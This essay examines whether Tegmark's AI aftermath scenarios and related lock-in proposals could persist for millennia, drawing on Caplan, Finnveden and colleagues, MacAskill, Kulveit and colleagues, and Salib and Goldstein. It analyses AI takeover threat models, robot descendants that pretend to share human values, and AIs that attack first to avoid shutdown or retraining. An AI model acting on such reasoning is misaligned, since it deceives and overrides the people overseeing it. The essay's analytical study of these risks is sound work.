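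The risk that an AI loses its goal also depends on how many times it redesigns itself. Prometheus, the AI in the Omega story, finishes its first redesign within an hour. An AI that redesigned itself once a day would do so about 3.65 million times in 10,000 years. It would have at least an even chance of keeping its goal throughout only if the chance of losing it in each redesign were no more than about one in 5.3 million. Redesigns would probably become rarer as the AI approached the limits of what physics allows, so most of the risk may come early.

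A ruler also has to control its own parts. Tegmark writes that Prometheus had to make sure that none of its modules, scattered over computers around the world, would revolt. A message takes about a tenth of a second to cross the Earth and return, which he estimates would feel like four months to a small AI that performs an operation every billionth of a second. The parts would have to make most decisions on their own, while each kept the shared goal.

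Tegmark concludes that nobody knows how to build a self-improving AI that is guaranteed to keep human-friendly goals, or whether it is possible. This applies to his four rulers, and if one of them lost its goal, people could not remove that ruler.

### The surveillance state and what ended earlier ones

In the 1984 scenario, a worldwide human government bans research that could lead to superintelligence. Tegmark thinks only a global totalitarian state could make humanity give up such a technology, because any country that kept it would eventually grow rich and strong enough to take over. His example is China, which invented gunpowder but developed firearms less aggressively than Europe and lost the First Opium War to Britain.

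Tegmark accepts that past totalitarian states generally proved unstable, but thinks technology has made such states more likely to last. Wolfgang Schmidt, a former lieutenant colonel in East Germany's secret police, recalled being able to tap only forty phones at a time. A future state could record every call, email and purchase on Earth and track everyone's location. Software far less capable than a human could search the records for signs of dissent.

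Power in this state lies with a bureaucracy whose rules nobody can change, rather than with a dictator, and people use the surveillance technology to keep one another in check. Officials have deleted the idea of superintelligence from the historical record, so most people don't know what they are missing. Tegmark says the state is "able to last for many millennia". He states this without hedging, as part of the story, and it is the chapter's firmest claim that a human-run society would last.

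The economist Bryan Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, had looked more closely at why earlier totalitarian regimes ended. In a draft excerpted on the economics website Econlib (2005), he asks whether their short lives were inherent or accidental. Military defeat ended Hitler's rule after less than thirteen years. After Mao's death, his successor Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives and began moving towards a market economy. Caplan writes that if such regimes were bound to be brief, totalitarianism probably isn't a global catastrophic risk, but if they ended by accident, future rulers could learn from their mistakes and stay in power indefinitely.

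In both cases a foreign army or a new leader brought the change, and neither regime fell to a popular uprising. Caplan thinks succession is the key to how long such a regime lasts. As long as free countries exist, a totalitarian state has to expose its possible future leaders to demoralizing influences from abroad. A world government would have no neighbours, so its future leaders would not encounter those influences. He therefore warns that people who want a world government to deal with other catastrophic risks may be preparing the way for something worse.

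Tegmark's state avoids both of these dangers, since it has no foreign enemies and no leader to replace. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the careers organization 80,000 Hours, adds popular resistance to the usual causes of collapse, which the state's surveillance is meant to prevent. The scenario thus guards against each known way such states have ended, which is a better argument for durability than most of the chapter offers.

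The bureaucracy could still fail. It would have to replace its staff every generation, or more than 300 times in 10,000 years, and each new group would have to keep enforcing rules that may not benefit them. Surveillance makes it hard for them to organize a change, but the state would have to stop every attempt. Rules that nobody can change are also a weakness if conditions change.

Tegmark raises this last problem himself when he discusses the people who guard an enslaved god, yet here he describes a rigid bureaucracy that lasts for many millennia. The two passages are partly compatible, because a government can last without being good. However, he mentions in the enslaved god passage that most organizations are short-lived, and this counts against the surveillance state as well.

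Econlib (2008) quotes Caplan's estimate of a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will arise within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. He admits that this involves a lot of guesswork. The figure also combines the chance that such a government arises with the chance that it then lasts, so 5% could mean a 10% chance of arising and a 50% chance of lasting, or the reverse. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, using what its profile calls a highly simplified calculation. The gap may partly reflect different time spans, since Caplan allows a thousand years for the government to appear.

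Even the more favourable reading of Caplan's figure gives limited support to "many millennia". If the state had a 50% chance of surviving each thousand years, its chance of surviving ten thousand would be about 0.1%. That chance would be much higher if the state's control strengthened over time, which is possible, but neither author shows that it would.

### Reversion

Reversion is the only scenario of the twelve in which an AI creates the new order and then destroys itself. The Omegas use Prometheus to take over the world and spread propaganda for the simple farming life of 1,500 years ago. An engineered pandemic then kills nearly 99% of people, including everyone who knows anything about science or technology, leaving about 100 million. Robots demolish the cities and teach the survivors to farm, fish and hunt with early medieval tools. The robots then dismantle one another, and a thermonuclear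 explosion vaporizes the last of them along with Prometheus.

After that, nobody enforces anything, and only ignorance keeps people from redeveloping technology. Tegmark says this gains humanity more than a thousand years. As a precedent, he mentions Roman technologies that people largely forgot for about a millennium and recovered in the Renaissance. He suggests that also erasing the knowledge of agriculture could extend the period.

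He thinks it unlikely that this could go on indefinitely without humanity either returning to high technology or going extinct. People have rediscovered lost technology before. Without high technology, they would have no defence against a large asteroid, and in about a billion years the warming Sun will boil the oceans away. He adds that it would be naive to count on people like us still being around in 100 million years, since humans have existed for less than 1% of that time.

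These are among the chapter's best-supported claims about durability, but they concern very different lengths of time. An argument about the next 100 million years doesn't help decide whether reversion would outlast the 10,000 years in the chapter's title. Over that period, rediscovery of lost technology is much more likely to end reversion. The survivors start with roughly the technology of 1,500 years ago, and people originally took about 1,500 years to get from there to computers.

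### Three endings

In the remaining scenarios humanity is gone, so asking whether they last is a little odd. Human extinction is almost by definition permanent, although an AI that had kept records of human DNA could perhaps bring people back. Tegmark makes no prediction about what the surviving machines do afterwards.

In the conquerors scenario, one or more AIs kill everyone. They may see people as a threat, perhaps because humans keep thousands of hydrogen bombs ready to launch, or they may want to use their atoms for something else. Tegmark expects this to be quick. He notes that humans have driven eight of the eleven elephant species extinct without a coordinated effort, and that elephants could hardly have foreseen the reasons or the methods.

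In the descendants scenario, AIs replace people gently. Every human is offered a lovable robot child that learns their values, and a worldwide one-child policy slowly reduces the population. Tegmark thinks the policy might be unnecessary, because falling birthrates could have the same effect. With one child per couple, ten billion people would take about a thousand years to die out. For most of that time, the world would look much like the one in the benevolent dictator scenario, and a change of policy could still save humanity until near the end.

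Tegmark argues that over billions of years, these two scenarios differ only in how the last human generations are treated. The robot children might be pretending to share human values until all the humans have died happy. He compares any promise the robots make to a will that nobody is left to enforce.

Humanity could end without superintelligence, either through a natural disaster or, much sooner, by destroying itself. Besides accidental nuclear war, Tegmark discusses the "doomsday device", which Kahn introduced in 1960 as a machine that deters attack by automatically killing everyone in response. One design would surround hydrogen bombs with cobalt, which would spread lethal radioactivity around the world. In another of Tegmark's examples, two superpowers each build swarms of tiny drones that kill everyone except people carrying that side's electronic tag. Because nobody carries both tags,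 nobody survives if war breaks out.

Tegmark doesn't think a nuclear war tomorrow would be likely to cause extinction, but he can't rule it out, since scientists recognized the danger of nuclear winter only about four decades into the nuclear age. His 99.995% is the chance of a war, and he gives no figure for the chance that humanity would end.

### Following the exits

Tegmark does not collect the ways in which one scenario could turn into another, but he mentions quite a few of them in the chapter:

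| Starting point | What happens | Result | How he puts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | AIs merge, or the smartest takes over | One ruling AI | Asks why this wouldn't happen |
| Libertarian utopia | Birthrates stay low | Extinction | "Could" |
| Egalitarian utopia | Progress creates superintelligence | One of the other scenarios | "May" |
| Egalitarian utopia | Everyone becomes a Vite | Extinction | Follows if everyone does |
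| Egalitarian utopia | People build a gatekeeper | Gatekeeper | A remedy they could choose |
| Several enslaved gods | One side strikes first | One enslaved god | "Could" |
| Several enslaved gods | The weaker side cuts corners | A free superintelligence | "Could" |
| One enslaved god | Technology outruns its controllers' wisdom | Self-destruction or a free superintelligence | "Could" |
| Reversion | Rediscovery or natural disaster | High technology or extinction | "Unlikely" to avoid both forever |

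No row in the table begins with the gatekeeper, protector god, benevolent dictator, zookeeper or 1984 scenario, or with any of the three endings. Tegmark mostly didn't look for ways out of these scenarios, so the missing rows don't show that the future almost always ends with a single ruler or with no people.

Tegmark argues that the state in 1984 would last, and the three endings are permanent because humans are extinct. For the other four scenarios, he explains why humans could not overthrow the AIs, and for the gatekeeper he also explains how the ban would work. But he assumes that the AIs would keep the same goals, which he questions two chapters later. If each of the four AIs had a 0.01% chance per year of losing its goal, it would have only a 37% chance of still ruling as intended after 10,000 years, and each scenario would need its own row in the table.

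### What readers were asked to choose

Tegmark invited readers to pick their favourite scenario in the Future of Life Institute's online survey. The first 14,866 respondents volunteered for a survey that accompanied his book, so they are unlikely to be typical of the public. They also answered several of the questions that open chapter 5.

The institute directed people who wanted a quick description of the scenarios to Conn's one-line summaries, which give no hint that the two utopias might not last. Someone who relied on them could have chosen the egalitarian utopia without learning that Tegmark expected it to turn into something else.

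Tegmark found no consensus among his friends and colleagues about which scenario was best, and those who liked one usually disliked something about it. The choice is harder because the scenarios also differ in how likely they are to last. The two utopias, in which people live without a master, are among those he most doubts would last, and the human society he most confidently describes as lasting is a police state. He suggests that people who want the egalitarian utopia to last build the gatekeeper, which means accepting a permanent limit on technology and trusting a superintelligence to keep its goal.

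## 2019 to 2025: rival classifications and the case that institutions could be made permanent

Tegmark assumed that his four AI rulers would keep their goals, although he doubted that anyone could guarantee it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argued in *AGI and Lock-in* that people might come close to a guarantee, because AI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen values for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. Two lists published in 2019 had classified futures by the course civilization takes and by the job AI does.

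### Four trajectories and five success stories

In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) imagine plotting the size of civilization against time, over the whole period in which it could exist. The line stays roughly level in a status quo trajectory and falls in a catastrophe trajectory. In a technological transformation trajectory, radical breakthroughs put civilization on a different course, and in an astronomical trajectory it expands beyond the Earth. The classes overlap, since a breakthrough could lead to either catastrophe or expansion.

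The fourteen authors, led by Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, think the status quo is unlikely to persist into the distant future, mainly because a civilization that stays as it is will die when the warming Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable. That reason does not apply to the next 10,000 years.

Compounding works much faster. An economy that grows by 2% a year will be about 400 million times as large after 1,000 years. Either growth continues and the world stops resembling today's, or it stops and ends a trend that defines today's world. Baum and colleagues admit that the status quo is open to interpretation, and they take it to mean a world without radical change in either its state or its trends. Few fast-growing things could meet that standard for long. World population might, because its growth is already slowing and it could level off without a sudden break.

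They define human civilization as any civilization that traces back to people alive today, even if robots run it. Tegmark's descendants scenario, in which robot children gently replace humanity, would therefore count as a transformation of human civilization rather than its end.

Also in 2019, the computer engineer Wei Dai compared five "success stories", meaning scenarios in which AI safety research leads to a good outcome. Dai didn't sort them into end states and interim ones, but the descriptions mostly settle the matter:

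| Role for AI | What it does | Lead it needs over other AIs | End state or interim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign singleton | Takes over the world and runs it according to human values | Large | End state |
| Pivotal tool | Performs one decisive but limited task, then waits for instructions | Large | Interim |
| Corrigible contender | Follows its users' short-term wishes while competing with other AIs | None | Unclear |
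| Interim quality-of-life improver | Cures diseases and solves similar problems while world powers hold back stronger AI | None | Interim |
| Research assistant | Helps a leading project to extend its lead | Small | Interim |

*Any further work on AI Safety Success Stories* notes that this list is mostly about the form AI ends up taking and leaves out the pathways there. It also leaves out what happens after an interim role ends. For example, a project that used a pivotal tool to shut down its rivals would then own a very powerful AI that obeys orders, which every government would want.

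The corrigible contender, which people can correct, is the hardest to classify. Dai thought it could not give up any capability for safety, because it has to keep pace with AIs that may not be safe at all. It could be permanent if safe AIs always remained as competitive as unsafe ones. Otherwise it would lose out, as Grace feared supervised genies might.

### What the 2022 argument claims

Finnveden and colleagues assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They don't assume superintelligence. They argue that with AGI, people could preserve a detailed record of their values, build AI systems that act on it faithfully, and prevent anything else from interfering.

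"AGI and Lock-in" defines an institution as very stable if it has a very high probability of persisting for a very long time. This is the probability an observer would assign after watching millions of civilizations like ours. Someone can therefore be 50% confident that an institution is very stable.

Their definition of lock-in is also unusual. A feature of the world becomes locked in when uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run drops sharply, even if people could still change it. They chose this wording because an AI designed to dislike a certain change might be able to make it but never do so.

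### Storing values

Writing let the Bible's authors influence people thousands of years later, but they recorded too little for anyone to know what they would have thought about new technology. AGI would make it possible to store whole minds. If people learn to emulate human brains, later generations could ask an institution's founders what they think. Otherwise, the founders could explain their views to an AI at length, including how to handle awkward cases, and leave it a huge amount of information about themselves.

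Computers can copy such a record without gradual corruption, because error-correcting codes detect and repair small faults. The same approach works for long calculations if several machines perform each step and the next step uses the most common answer. The hardware needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a million steps to a trillion roughly doubles it.

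Protecting against larger accidents requires copies in different places. Suppose there are ten copies, each with a 1% chance of destruction in any year, and lost copies are replaced annually. If the accidents are unrelated, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is one in 10²⁰, and the total risk over a trillion years is about one in 100 million. In practice, almost all the danger would come from events that could destroy every copy at once, which is why Finnveden and colleagues conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could erase the values.

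This seems to be the strongest part of the argument, but a perfect copy of the founders' values is useful only if somebody acts on it.

### Acting on them without drift

To act on the record, an institution needs AIs that share its goals. Building such AIs is the alignment problem, which nobody had solved when Finnveden and colleagues wrote. They think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of it. Human-level AIs would be enough, and they could be slow and expensive to run, because a dominant institution could ban its competitors. The institution could also spend years examining how an AI thinks before trusting it. The AI's values wouldn't have to match the founders' exactly, since one slightly imperfect handover to an AI might be better for the founders than hundreds of imperfect handovers between human generations.

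If people deploy AGI widely before solving even this version, the authors expect misaligned AIs to end up ruling the world. Unsolved alignment is therefore a serious objection to the claim that people could make their own values permanent, but it gives no reason to expect short-lived human governments to continue. The authors don't discuss whether the misaligned AIs could build stable institutions.

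An AI that starts out aligned might still change. Error correction ensures that a computer carries out its program correctly, but a correctly running program can learn something that alters its goals, as in Tegmark's example of an AI meant to save souls that discovers there are none. Finnveden and colleagues accept that individual AIs may drift and ask how an institution could keep its direction despite this. It could frequently reset its AIs to an earlier state. For a hard decision, it could load the original version, explain the situation and ask for a ruling. It could also put the question to many copies with slightly different experiences and take the majority view.

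Voting is very effective against random mistakes. If each copy gets 1% of decisions wrong and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote of three copies errs about once in 3,400 decisions, and a majority vote of eleven about once in 2.3 billion. But if a clever argument misleads every copy in one decision out of a thousand, a million copies would make that mistake as often as three.

Testing has a similar gap, because an AI could behave well except when it sees something its testers cannot produce, such as the factors of an enormous number that nobody has yet factored. The paper suggests supervising an AI whenever it meets such an input and examining its inner workings for signs that it plans to misbehave. The paper considers it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay could develop AGI that is transparent enough for this.

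Unforeseen situations are a harder problem. The original AI can't give a ruling on a world it doesn't understand, so someone has to brief it, and whoever does can influence the ruling. The paper proposes briefing several copies in different ways and letting them argue. This would probably work well after a century. After a million years, the AI might have to learn so much that it would no longer closely resemble the original.

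As a last resort, the institution could forbid the kinds of thinking that might change its values, or stop technological and social progress altogether. A society that never changes would rarely face new questions, though it might also never leave the Earth. The authors hope that few institutions would suppress philosophy, but they concede that institutions which pursue it freely might all end up behaving in much the same way. In that case, an institution could stabilize some values only by restricting thought.

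### What ended earlier governments

Every long-lived government of the past has ended or changed a great deal. Finnveden and colleagues discuss four causes of this and argue that each might disappear.

The Aztec empire had lasted about a century when Spanish conquistadors and their native allies invaded and ended it. Outsiders can also change a country without conquering it. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns, but its government began to rearm after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would have no outsiders on Earth to fear. The paper claims only that such a government is feasible, and notes that it hasn't been technologically possible for long, so its absence so far is weak evidence about the future.

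Ageing and death force regimes to find new leaders, and Caplan stressed the danger this poses to them. But the paper also mentions a then-unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would rule for only four more years if nobody aged. Both could be right if most dictators lose power in other ways, while the few who die in office leave it to someone who changes course. Medicine might abolish ageing, and AIs don't age, but if Sandberg is right, this would do little to prolong the rule of a dictator who still faced the other dangers.

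New technologies and ways of living can favour new values. Agriculture brought larger groups together and probably made people more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped spread Protestantism. This source of change would end once civilization had invented everything important. Even before then, a group that dominated the world could probably keep its power through such changes, because no invention is likely to favour a powerless group's values enough to let that group take over.

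New technology could still force such a group to choose between its aims. Suppose an institution wants to stay in power, do what a population wants, and leave that population's beliefs alone. If an invention leads people to want a different institution, the existing one has to give up one of these aims. Tegmark's protector god, which wants people to be happy and to feel in control, might face a similar choice.

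Rebellions often succeed because soldiers and police join them or stand aside. AIs that shared the institution's goal would do neither, and there could be enough of them to defeat any human rebellion. Not needing human helpers is the largest departure from history, since even the worst tyrants have depended on them.

Most of these answers assume an institution that already dominates the world and has loyal AIs. They are better at explaining why such an institution would stay in power than how it would gain power.

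### Rivals, disasters and the time available

Finnveden and colleagues call an institution dominant if it has uncontested military and economic power, can produce any number of reliably aligned AIs, and tries to keep its position. They think a large majority of the world's powers could create one by agreement.

Such an institution could assign an AI to watch every person. In 2022, renting hardware with at least roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost $700 trillion a year, about seven times the world's economic output. But the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. At that rate, the same surveillance would cost between $2.3 trillion and $117 trillion a year after ten years, and AGI could make the world much richer in the meantime.

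According to the paper, so much surveillance would probably be unnecessary. It might be enough to control very destructive weapons and unauthorized space travel, since people who escaped could build a rival civilization. There would usually be no need to censor ideas, because loyal AIs would not be tempted by them. The main uncertainty is cybersecurity, because a hack could do more damage in a world with centralized power than in one without.

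They take natural disasters less seriously. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated the existential risk from them at about one in 10,000 per century. At that rate, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving a million years of natural disasters and almost no chance of surviving ten million. A civilization of AIs should do much better, because it would not catch diseases and could run on nuclear power if dust from an asteroid impact or a volcano blocked out the Sun for years.

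Even a dominant institution from Earth might be weaker than an alien civilization. Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, argues that even a power that ruled Earth's civilization for a very long time would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years, so "forever just isn't at issue". Finnveden and colleagues largely agree, and estimate that the first sighting of another civilization is billions of years away. A billion years is still 100,000 times as long as the 10,000 years in Tegmark's chapter title.

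Expansion into space could also create rivals from within. A commenter on *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* argues that star systems could not communicate often enough to stop their cultures from diverging. *AGI and Lock-in* replies that colonies don't need to communicate if each carries the same stable values, and that a procedure agreed in advance could settle any differences when they meet. But as with Bostrom's galactic singleton, more colonies mean more chances of defection. An institution that only wanted to outlive the Earth could settle a few neighbouring systems and keep checking them.

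The authors are most confident that a society could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, since that is compatible with complete stagnation. They are less sure about trillions of years, but leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could last that long, and they give its feasibility at least a 20% probability. They consider the arguments about storing values and preventing disruption solid, and the argument about aligned AIs somewhat less certain, because they can't rule out every source of drift.

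### Possible but not necessarily likely

The authors argue that people could build permanent institutions. They say much less about whether anyone will, and they accept that almost nobody may want an institution that its founders could not later change.

They do give some reasons to expect attempts. Past rulers wanted their influence to last. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every Egyptian god but one, and the old religion returned after his death. He might have prevented this with the means to do so. Less tyrannical groups could want permanence too, for example to protect personal freedom or to ban weapons that could destroy civilization. Some might fix only the conditions under which later generations decide what to do, which is close to what the philosopher William MacAskill later called "viatopia". A very rich society could easily afford any of these.

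The speed of AI might also push rulers towards stability. If AIs make wars and revolutions happen a thousand times faster, people who just want to live out their natural lives in safety will have to prevent centuries' worth of upheaval. Once they have arranged that, making the arrangement last much longer might take little extra effort.

The authors also argue more generally that if society has some fixed chance of entering a stable state each year, it will eventually enter one. Like Bostrom's argument about recurrent collapse, this depends on the chance not falling too quickly. But that is a weak objection here, because a world in which every kind of lock-in had become permanently very unlikely would already be stable in that respect.

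The strongest reason to doubt that institutions could be made permanent is the difficulty of getting rival powers to agree. AGI might help, because rivals could jointly design AIs that embody a compromise and give them the power to enforce it. Bostrom's 2004 alliance of uploads needed binding commitments of this sort. The rivals would still have to agree on the compromise and trust the AIs they had built.

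### The gatekeeper and the surveillance state again

Finnveden and colleagues' argument makes Tegmark's gatekeeper, which prevents anyone from building a second superintelligence, look more durable. In 2017 Tegmark stipulated that the gatekeeper's goal would survive self-improvement. Under their argument, self-improvement is unnecessary, because a dominant institution could enforce the ban with human-level AIs that never redesign themselves and check them regularly against stored originals. The institution could also ask those originals, or emulations of its founders, whether a heavily enhanced upload counts as a superintelligence.

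A gatekeeper made up of human-level AIs would have to be more intrusive than the one Tegmark had in mind. The AIs would struggle to stay hidden, and they would need to control dangerous weapons and space travel as well as AI research. Controlling weapons would make nuclear war less likely, but the ban could still outlast the people living under it.

AGI could make a surveillance state more stable. AI officials would never retire, so the state would not have to keep replacing its staff, and AI police would never join a revolt. AIs that remembered the founders' intentions could also apply rigid rules more sensibly to new conditions. But Tegmark's human-run surveillance state forbids research that could lead to superintelligence, and it relies on software far less capable than a human. To get these benefits, it would have to adopt AGI and let it enforce a ban on more advanced AI. The authors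 think weaker AI might be enough for extreme stability, but they don't argue for this in any detail. Their argument therefore gives little support to the claim that a state run by human officials would be stable.

They suggest that an institution could be stable against everything except democratic decisions, a more attractive possibility for people who want humans in charge. Loyal AIs would prevent revolutions, coups and invasions, while citizens could still vote to change the laws. Such a democracy might last as long as a police state, but voters could end it unless the founders denied them that power.

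### MacAskill on events that shape the far future

MacAskill used the argument for another purpose in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Some people who care about the distant future concentrate on preventing extinction because they expect the effects of everything else to fade over time. MacAskill replies that several events likely in our lifetimes could influence how good the future is for as long as civilization lasts. History's turbulence so far doesn't rule out later stability, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably before it settles into a slot.

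He prefers the term "path-dependence" to "lock-in" because it doesn't require anything to stay fixed. If the United States or China became dominant after the creation of superintelligence, its system of government might later change dramatically, yet the future could still be predictably better or worse because of which country won. This requires less than the durability in Tegmark's scenarios, since the effects can outlast the original outcome.

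Much of the essay adds to the ways in which power or values could persist:

- Stalin might have lived indefinitely as an upload and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.
- A regime could design its citizens to support it. It would then need no surveillance, because nobody would want to rebel.
- People might alter their own minds so that no evidence could ever shake their religion or their loyalty to a party.
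- If defending a star system is much easier than conquering it, whoever settles it first could keep it indefinitely.

The designed citizens would make a dictatorship self-enforcing, and so more stable than Tegmark's police state, which has to catch every plot. The point about star systems matters for worlds with many rulers because it describes a balance of power that could last without enforcement. MacAskill also thinks countries could make binding treaties if they could verify that all their military and police AIs would obey the treaties. Either mechanism might resolve Tegmark's doubt that several superintelligences could keep the peace for millennia, though a sufficiently broad treaty would in effect create a singleton.

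Forethought calls one process "lock-in escape velocity". A government that can secure its power for ten years uses that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. Even if the risk of losing power is 5% in every stage, doubling the length of each stage makes an enormous difference. With a 5% risk per decade, the government would have practically no chance of lasting 10,000 years. With stages that double, its chances are much better:

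| Period | Stages needed | Survival with a 5% risk in every stage | Survival if the 5% halves at each stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 1 million years | 17 | 42% | 90% |
| 1 trillion years | 37 | 15% | 90% |

This gives a reason why risk might fall fast enough for an arrangement to be permanent, which Bostrom's remark about the durability of a surveillance society did not. But it doesn't show that governments will reduce risk that fast. Many past rulers used each year in power to secure the next and still lost power, although none of them had AGI.

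MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by only about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. If he is right, most of the uncertainty will remain in 2100.

He also questions whether human extinction would end civilization permanently. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would eventually rebuild civilization. If higher intelligence never evolved again on Earth, he gives aliens about an even chance of settling this part of the cosmos. Humanity would be gone in Tegmark's self-destruction scenario, but the absence of any successor might be temporary.

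*MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson's 2022 response to an earlier version of the case, doubts that one AI would suddenly outgrow all others and take over. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* accepts that events could narrow the range of possible futures, but objects that this need not make the future better or worse on average. Immortal rulers might entrench their mistakes, or they might learn from them and grow far wiser than people who die after eighty years. This is a good objection to working on a mechanism without knowing whether it would make the future better or worse, but it does not weaken the claim about persistence.

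### What the founders meant

To illustrate how an AI could enforce a constitution, MacAskill imagines Americans consulting the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton instead of the Supreme Court. The example is less reassuring than he intends, because perfect copies of the two men would have preserved their disagreement about what the Constitution allowed. In 1791, three years after it was ratified, Hamilton wanted a national bank and Madison argued that the Constitution didn't allow one.

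A single founder would not avoid the problem, because people often hold principles that conflict in cases they have never considered. Finnveden and colleagues expect that an institution could usually find out why its AIs disagreed and adjust their design. If it couldn't, it could choose an imperfect but not catastrophic answer and prevent similar questions from coming up again.

That would preserve the institution, but each answer the AIs gave would be a decision the founders never made. If the AIs settled one contested question every century, they would settle 10,000 in a million years. The rulings could add up to something the founders would have rejected, even if every AI remained loyal and every copy of the original text stayed intact.

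## 2024 to 2026: whether markets and law can preserve a human share

Tegmark doubted in 2017 that machines would keep respecting human property in his libertarian utopia scenario, but he spent only a few paragraphs on the question. Since 2024, other writers have argued both sides in detail. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argued in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that if AIs could own property and make contracts, they and humans would gain far more from trade than from war. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could permanently lose their influence even if no AI ever tries to take over.

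### Why institutions serve people now

According to Kulveit and colleagues, people keep economies, cultures and states roughly in line with what they want partly through deliberate actions such as voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. These systems also can't run without human work and thought, so whoever is in charge has to keep people reasonably healthy, skilled and willing. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence does more than deliberate action to keep the systems in line with what people want. It is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

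In the economy, the dependence works through wages. For over a century, about 60% of American output has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. If AI does that work for less, the money goes elsewhere and businesses have less reason to produce what people want. A company that kept people in its important jobs would lose business to one that didn't. People would also stop learning skills that they expected machines to take over, which would make it harder to manage without them.

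Wages might collapse with little warning. In a simplified model in the paper, they rise at first and then collapse before machines have taken over every task. A decade of rising wages would therefore be weak evidence that human incomes were safe.

Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Countries that wanted skilled workers and motivated armies had reason to pay for schools and extend political rights, and in South Korea and Taiwan this helped turn autocracies into democracies after two generations. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to "rentier states", which are funded by oil or similar income and can more easily ignore their citizens. AI could also replace the police and soldiers who might otherwise refuse to fire on a crowd.

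In the more speculative argument about culture, ideas and customs compete for human hosts. A custom that ruined its community usually died out with it, which limited how harmful a culture could become. Once AIs can create ideas and pass them on to one another, an idea could spread even if it left people much worse off. An early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data for later AIs, and models from other companies now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. But Sydney did little harm, and the old limit on harmful customs was never very strict, since practices such as foot-binding lasted for centuries in successful societies.

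### How one loss speeds up the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections that let one system correct another, as when the government regulates the market, can also spread damage. The tobacco industry used its profits for decades to influence laws and public attitudes. As companies that replace people with AI grow richer, they can lobby against rules that protect human jobs, and weaker rules will make them richer still.

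A remedy may also just move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI to pay everyone an income, nobody starves, but people depend on a government that no longer depends on them. If it protects them from manipulative AI-made culture, it gains control over what they read and hear. Giving voters more power over the government leaves it more exposed to AI's influence on their beliefs.

In a made-up example, people lose 1% of their remaining influence over the economy, culture and the state each year. Their influence halves in about 69 years and falls to a tenth in about 230. If losses in each area also speed up the decline in the others, raising the annual rate from 1% towards 6% as human influence disappears, their influence halves in about 32 years and falls to a tenth in about 67. If people instead used their influence in one area to repair losses in another, the decline could slow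 or stop. Kulveit and colleagues expect the losses to spread, because the incentive to replace people is much the same in each area. This can happen without anyone planning it, if companies cut costs and governments keep up with their rivals.

In the milder outcome the paper describes, people stay rich but matter less and less. The paper compares this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better tools and wider audiences for their art than ever but are marginal in the states around them. In the worse outcome, AIs outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities. The paper treats the state that replaces human influence as durable, calling the loss of influence "effectively irreversible", and says this loss could plausibly lead to human extinction.

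The evidence is better for the decline than for its permanence. Rentier states show that governments can neglect citizens they don't need, but those citizens can still rebel, and the soldiers sent to stop them are human. For the loss to be permanent, machines would have to run and defend everything without human help. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which critiques this and another gradual scenario, points out that such accounts assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. If progress stalled while people still ran the power stations or the army, they would keep some leverage, and the decline might stop partway.

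### Laws that AIs need for themselves

Hanson compared humans with retirees in a 2009 blog post, before he used the comparison in *The Age of Em*. He suggested that people think about future robots as they would about a country to retire to, and care mostly about whether the locals respect their property. In the passage reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, he argues that people could have a long and prosperous future if robots keep the peace with humans under the same law they use among themselves. Humans could then use their savings to buy a "comfortable if not central place" in the robots' world.

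This argument works even if people have nothing useful to sell, as long as seizing their property would make the AIs' own property less safe. Suppose AIs value next year's income 2% less than this year's, and that seizing all human property would add a 0.1% yearly risk of each AI later losing its own. The added risk would cut the value of everything the AIs own by about 4.8%, so as a group they would gain from the seizure only if people owned more than about 4.8% of all property. A small human share would therefore be safer than a large one, and the AIs would have the most to gain from seizure early on, when people still owned most things.

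But the added risk might be close to zero, because AIs could agree to remove legal protection only from humans, as North American settlers did with indigenous peoples. Hanson's condition that the law is the same for everyone therefore needs the most support. It would be easier to meet if people and AIs owned shares in the same companies and funds, because nobody could then seize the human shares without damaging the rest. It also requires more than one AI.

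### Attack or trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in the published version of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider AIs roughly as capable as people, with somewhat different goals. Under current law, an AI is its owner's property, and a company that can get a more obedient version will switch off or retrain the old one. An AI that expects this has a reason to attack first, and people who expect an attack have a reason to switch it off sooner. Threatening the AI with punishment does not deter it, because it already expects to be switched off or retrained.

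They represent this as a game in which each side either attacks the other, aiming to disable it permanently, or leaves it alone:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

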